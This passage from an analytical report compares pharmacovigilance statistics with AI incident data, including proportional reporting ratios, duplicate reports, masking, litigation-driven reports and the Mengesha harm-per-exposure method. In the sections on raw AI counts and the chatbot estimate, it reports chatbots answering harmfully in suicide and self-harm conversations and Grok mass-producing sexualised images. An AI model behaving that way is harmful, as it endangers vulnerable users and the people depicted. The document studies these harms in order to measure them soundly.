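Outside expert firms reviewed 6,376 findings and rejected 367, or 6%. This is a modest gain from a step that Anthropic calls its bottleneck, though the firms also write the reports and assess severity. Checking for duplicates first would probably save maintainers more time, because the ledger had more than four duplicates for every finding the firms rejected.

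Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, under a policy that Stenberg (2026) sets out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Every report gets a tag that shows whether the maintainers have assessed it and what they decided, and anyone can object. Readers can therefore see disagreements about severity, which they can't see from the NVD's single scores. The policy is too new to tell whether it saves time.

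Reporting rules for AI models could borrow the demonstration but would have to change its contents. A report could include the exact input, the model version, the number of attempts and the number of failures, rather than a single transcript. Six double doses in 300 attempts, for example, gives an estimated rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, and the developer can repeat the test after a repair. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting duties can swamp a system with poor data, so they would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. A count of attempts fits the voluntary reports better, because a person who has just been harmed by a chatbot's advice should not have to repeat the question 300 times before reporting the harm.

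## How record errors distort warnings and trends

An error in one record does little damage by itself, but errors matter when people combine thousands of records into a warning about a product or a chart of rising harm. Drug regulators receive too many reports to read each one closely, so they use statistics to choose which to read first. Researchers have measured how faulty records change those statistics.

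### A ratio that needs no sales figures

Suppose a blood-pressure tablet has 400 reports, four of which describe liver failure. A regulator who doesn't know how many people take the tablet cannot calculate the risk. But the regulator can check whether liver failure makes up a larger share of the tablet's reports than of the reports about other drugs. This kind of comparison is a measure of disproportionality. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one of the simplest:

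proportional reporting ratio = (product's reports of the event ÷ all the product's reports) ÷ (other products' reports of the event ÷ all other products' reports)

If 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs describe liver failure, both shares are 1% and the ratio is 1.0.

Evans and colleagues flagged a drug and an event as a possible signal, meaning a link worth investigating, if there were at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the event were equally common in both groups, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about one time in 20. They tried the rule on 15 new drugs with many British reports and got 481 alerts. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' diseases, and 17% needed further investigation.

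*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists another common rule, which requires at least three or five reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. With a minimum of five, Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 1.6 million alerts in FAERS, or 21% of all drug-event pairs in the database, so many that an alert can only be a reason to read the reports.

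The ratio is useful because some large errors cancel out. If sales of the tablet double, it may have eight reports of liver failure among 800, and the ratio stays at 1.0. The ratio also stays the same if doctors report only 5% of reactions, provided they underreport liver failure and rashes equally.

However, the ratio compares the mix of events, not their frequency. A drug with one serious side effect and hardly any others will have a high ratio for that side effect, even if another drug causes it just as often. The same guidance therefore warns against using these ratios to rank drugs by risk. It cites a review of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which had overstated their results. The ratios do contain some information about risk, though. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research that found a correlation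 between these ratios and the relative risks measured in epidemiological studies.

### Eight copies of one patient

Now suppose that eight unlinked copies of one liver-failure report enter the database.

| | Liver failure | All reports | Share | Ratio | Chi-squared | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.0% | | | |
| Tablet, no duplicates | 4 | 400 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0 | No |
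| Tablet, five extra copies | 9 | 405 | 2.2% | 2.2 | 6 | Yes |
| Tablet, eight extra copies | 12 | 408 | 2.9% | 2.9 | 15 | Yes |

The tablet now meets all three conditions of the alert rule, although only four patients had liver failure. The rule based on confidence intervals gives the same false alarm, with an interval from about 1.7 to 5.2, because the formula counts each copy as another patient. The opposite mistake, merging 12 patients' reports into four, would remove a real signal.

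Schilder and colleagues traced the reports behind a supposed link between the cancer drug niraparib and a rare lung disease to what was probably one patient. The original study had counted 16 reports and calculated a reporting odds ratio of 471. This measure divides the odds that a report about the drug describes the event by the same odds for other drugs. With one report instead of 16, the ratio would have been about 29. That still looks alarming, but a single case would not have met the minimum of three. The European Medicines Agency advises analysts to limit false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio. A higher minimum number of reports protects against chance findings but not against duplicate reports of the same case.

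Duplicates can also exaggerate a signal that would exist without them. Kiguba and colleagues describe a set of quinine reports that contained duplicates. Removing those duplicates would lower the ratio by about a fifth if the other reports had no duplicates, and by less if they did.

Both examples were found because someone investigated a particular signal, so they are weak evidence of how often duplicates cause false alarms. Janiczak and colleagues think that removing duplicates, even imperfectly, is probably better for finding signals than leaving them in, but they did not measure the effect.

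### How one drug hides another

The ratio can also mislead when every report about the drug is correct. Suppose the tablet really does cause liver failure, which appears in 12 of its 400 reports, a ratio of 3.0. Then a lawsuit over a different drug brings in 5,000 reports, 4,000 of them about liver failure. The comparison group now has 5,000 liver-failure reports among 105,000, or 4.8%, and the tablet's ratio falls to 0.63. The signal disappears though nothing about the tablet has changed, an effect statisticians call masking. Recalculating the ratio without the other drug's reports brings the signal back.

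Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, looked for masking in almost 50,000 pairs of drugs and events. Another product masked the signal to some degree in about 60% of the pairs in the European database and 84% of those in a Pfizer database. Important masking occurred in only 0.003% of pairs and mainly affected events with few reports. Removing the product that caused the most masking barely changed how the methods ranked the pairs.

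Yet it also revealed 974 new alerts in the European database, some of them for true side effects. Both results can hold because a small change in a ratio can move it from just below an alert threshold to just above. Masking therefore matters more to a regulator who uses a fixed threshold than to one who works down a ranked list.

The drug with the most reports of an event causes the strongest masking, according to a companion paper by Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality*. In children's reports, vaccines are a likely source of masking. Ferrajolo (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, found that removing vaccine reports changed the ratios for other drugs, and that the effect depended on how often people reported the event after vaccination. Fever is common in vaccine reports,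 so removing them lowers the background share of fever and raises every other drug's ratio for it. Removing them has the opposite effect for events that people rarely report after vaccination.

Unmasking does not always reveal a new signal. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the reports about the drugs under comparison, so it could have hidden signals, including its own. It still had no strong signal when the researchers compared it with all children's drugs instead. But when they used methylphenidate alone as the comparison, the other drugs' signals grew 4.8-fold. The choice of comparison group can therefore matter as much as the quality of the records.

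### Cleaning up a signal of 158

The most detailed recent test concerns osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 47 drugs with strong signals in 20.7 million deduplicated FAERS reports. They then looked for signals that came from coding, lawsuits or the patients' diseases.

Coding was a problem because the general term "osteonecrosis" does not say which bone is affected. Some bone drugs are known to damage the jaw, and reports of that damage can end up under the general term. Qi and colleagues removed 9,804 of 33,964 reports, nearly all because they also mentioned a mouth, tooth or jaw problem. They also set aside six of the 47 drugs because most of their osteonecrosis reports named the jaw.

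Lawsuits had a larger effect. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug and the subject of mass litigation in the United States, had the highest ratio. Lawyers sent 5,937 of its 7,027 osteonecrosis reports, and health professionals sent 148. Qi and colleagues recalculated the ratios using only reports from health professionals.

| Drug | Use | Odds ratio, all reports | Odds ratio, health professionals only | Share of cases from lawyers |
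|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenofovir disoproxil | HIV | 157.9 | 6.33 | 84.5% |
| Emtricitabine | HIV | 45.8 | 4.79 | 79.1% |
| Efavirenz | HIV | 38.9 | 2.22 | 80.4% |
| Testosterone | Hormone deficiency | 2.75 | 8.94 | 2.4% |
| Voxelotor | Sickle-cell disease | 5.06 | 23.2 | 0.8% |

Tenofovir's ratio fell by 96%. Databases with few or no lawyers' reports of osteonecrosis gave similar results, with ratios of 6.24 in Canada and 10.5 in Japan, though the Canadian figure rests on three cases. Among Japanese reports about people with HIV, the ratio was only 2.75, so the disease or its other treatments probably explain part of the ratio that remained.

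Removing only the reports marked as coming from lawyers left 46 of the 47 signals, probably because many law firms' clients are recorded as consumers. Restricting the analysis to reports from health professionals left 35.

Cleaning can also strengthen a misleading signal, as it did for the sickle-cell drug voxelotor. Its ratio rose more than fourfold when only professionals' reports counted, but sickle-cell disease itself causes osteonecrosis. When Qi and colleagues compared voxelotor only with other drugs for the same disease, the ratio was 0.97. Once they held the disease constant, they found no clear excess for 14 of the 27 drugs that had passed both the jaw and the lawsuit checks. Steroids such as dexamethasone are a well-known cause of osteonecrosis, and their signals hardly changed when only professionals' reports counted (5.52 and 5.42).

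The same data show masking. The researchers calculated ratios for 34 drugs that have no plausible link to osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins. The median ratio was 0.16, though one might expect about 1 for such drugs. Removing the reports about the drugs that dominated the database's osteonecrosis cases raised other drugs' ratios about 2.35-fold. A drug that modestly increased the risk could easily have gone unnoticed.

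The effect of cleaning drug names is less clear. Qi and colleagues converted brand names to active ingredients for 97.7% of the reports but did not compare the signals before and after. The conversion can itself produce odd results. Some tablets combine vitamin D with alendronate, a bone drug linked to jaw osteonecrosis, and splitting them into their ingredients also counts their cases under vitamin D. Vitamin D had a ratio of 23, which the researchers sensibly attribute to its use alongside bone drugs.

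### Claims built on raw AI counts

Most public claims about AI incidents use simpler statistics than these. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had passed the total for 2024. Incidents in which people used AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022.

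These figures describe the database correctly, but they do not show that AI has become more dangerous to use. ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later. If harm per user had stayed the same, incidents involving ChatGPT would have more than doubled. AIID also covers cars, face recognition and much else, so ChatGPT's growth is not a valid correction for the total. Atherton, the AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention.

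The eightfold rise is also less reliable because the incidents were categorized by a language model that its developers had not yet fully validated. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, according to the same tool. Concluding from this that AI systems had become fairer would be just as risky, because journalists may have found discrimination less newsworthy in a year of deepfakes and chatbot delusions.

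Incident counts also don't show how large each incident was. By one estimate, xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026, after an update, but a database could reasonably record the whole episode as one incident.

The Guardian headline called an AIID blog post a "study", which shows how quickly such claims gain authority. The post claimed that deepfake-enabled fraud had become the default. Testing that claim requires knowing what share of all frauds use deepfakes, but a database of AI incidents leaves out frauds that don't involve AI. Abraham and colleagues, who include AIID's founder, treat the episode as evidence that the public wants such judgements and that those who make them need to be careful. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure, but concluded that the available data were insufficient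 to tell.

### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method to distinguish a more dangerous system from a more widely used one. The analyst defines a precise question, then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The best source is a direct count, such as compulsory crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

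Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per use. The result falls into one of four categories, or is "unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

These labels do not measure total harm. A problem can be labelled "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, if use rises faster than the risk per use falls.

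Their main example compares the harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm that they estimated for American users with all conversations on the subject.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm per relevant conversation fell by 44%, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. A raw count of harmful conversations would make it look as if chatbots had become more dangerous.

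They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew thousands of random values within those limits. This gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating (falling harm per use), 9.8% to escalating (rising harm per use) and 31.6% to unclassifiable. Applying the stated factors directly gives about 82%, 14% and 4%, so the published weights seem to include extra uncertainty. Either way, falling harm per use comes out about six times as likely as rising harm per use.

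### Testing the chatbot estimate

The harm and exposure estimates are both calculated from the number of American chatbot users and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for the percentage of users who show signs of suicidal intent, so these numbers cancel when one estimate is divided by the other. If the true percentage were 1.5%, both estimates would be ten times as large, but the harmful share would still fall from 60% to 33%.

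The fall therefore comes almost entirely from the drop in the share of poor answers. Using OpenAI's published test results, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT answered poorly in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to every company's chatbots.

That is a bold assumption, since OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main chatbots had fallen to about 60% by late 2025. But if rivals had handled 40% of the relevant conversations throughout 2025 and made no progress, with 60% of their answers still poor, the overall harmful share would still have fallen from 60% to 44% (0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60%). To cancel the improvement, rivals would have had to answer badly every time. If they had started with a quarter of the conversations and only 30% poor answers in 2024, their share of poor answers would have had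 to reach about 80%.

Things could still have gotten worse for some group without the average showing it. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to services that let users talk to invented characters. The largest of these services, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's results don't measure how Character.AI's characters respond.

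OpenAI's percentages are a bigger weakness, because they come from conversations chosen to be difficult. If poor answers were a tenth as common in ordinary conversations in both years, the harmful share would be 6% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, and the trend would be the same. But if the older model already handled ordinary conversations well and the newer one improved only on difficult ones, harm per use would have hardly changed, and total harm would have roughly tripled along with use. Outside researchers could check this by scoring a random sample of real conversations from both years, but only OpenAI has those.

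Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. The annual total rose, but on the researchers' own assumptions, harmful conversations rose to roughly 600,000 in July and then fell to about 130,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and a reversal within one period.

### When a bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database records 5% of incidents every year and the true number rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the recorded number rises from 50 to 75. Both recorded totals are far too low, but the 50% increase is correct.

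The recorded counts would also be 50 and 75 if 1,000 incidents happened each year and the share recorded rose from 5% to 7.5%. That share could rise because of a wave of publicity, a law that forced companies to publish their incidents, or a new model that let more articles through.

Drug databases contain a likely example of a trend distorted by changes in reporting and coding. Medication errors and similar problems made up 1.4% of the adverse events that FAERS received from the Americas before 2015 and 5.1% afterwards. The share in VigiBase rose almost identically, and in VAERS it rose from 0.7% to 5.4%. Because the rise appeared in several databases and among several kinds of reporter, Panajotovikj and Mestres think coders and reporters had started to pay more attention to such errors. This is plausible, but a real increase in errors could have produced the same pattern.

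Some biases distort a trend even when they are stable. Suppose a database always records 20% of dramatic incidents and 1% of quiet ones.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Quiet incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| True total | 1,100 | 1,550 |
| Recorded total | 30 | 25 |

The actual number of incidents rises by 41% while the recorded number falls by 17%, because the mix has shifted towards incidents that the database usually misses. This is a realistic risk for AI, where the most common uses change every few years. Trends calculated separately for dramatic and quiet incidents would both be correct.

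A constant number of false entries also distorts trends. If a database adds 20 false entries every year while real ones double from 10 to 20, the yearly total rises from 30 to 40, an increase of only a third.

Drug regulators can reduce some of these problems by following a ratio over time instead of a count. The European Medicines Agency notes that ratios are less sensitive to changes in a drug's use or to general publicity about it, because these affect all the drug's reports. But publicity about one side effect still changes the ratio. Eight people's reports of liver failure prompted by a television programme change it as much as eight copies of one report. The ratio can also change because the rest of the database has changed, and it moves slowly once a drug has many reports.

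### Comparing one AI product with another

An analyst could calculate the same ratios for AI incidents. Suppose a news-based database has 100 incidents about one chatbot, 20 of them involving self-harm, and 300 about its rivals, 30 of them involving self-harm. The ratio is 2.0 and chi-squared is 6.9, enough for an alert under the rule for drugs. But suppose ten of the 20 were reported only because a lawsuit led journalists to look for similar stories about this chatbot. Without those ten, the ratio would be 1.1.

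The method also depends on a suitable comparison group. According to the European Medicines Agency, the other reports should cover a diverse set of products, most of them unrelated to the event, so that they show its background frequency. News databases do not provide this background, because journalists rarely write about a chatbot's trivial mistakes, whereas patients do report headaches and rashes. Comparing a chatbot with self-driving cars would give a very high ratio for self-harm simply because people do not discuss their distress with cars. Restricting the comparison to chatbots is more sensible, but then one or two famous products dominate the group and can mask signals for the rest.

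Many records do not name the right product. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, news reports name Meta but usually not the tool that made the video. A company can therefore have many recorded incidents because it owns a large platform, while the developer of the software fraudsters use most has none.

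Even with perfect records, the ratio could make a safer product look more dangerous. Suppose two chatbots have equal use and ten self-harm incidents each, but the first has ten incidents of other kinds and the second has 190. Self-harm makes up half of the first chatbot's incidents and 5% of the second's, a ratio of 10. Yet both chatbots carry the same self-harm risk, and the first is much safer overall.

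Product ratios from news-based data are therefore unsuitable for ranking AI products or for supporting a claim that one is more dangerous than another. They might still help editors decide which incidents to read first, if the editors first merge duplicates and compare similar products. Evans and colleagues could check their alerts against known side effects, but AI researchers have no comparable list of confirmed harms for each product, so they cannot tell how many of the alerts would be false.
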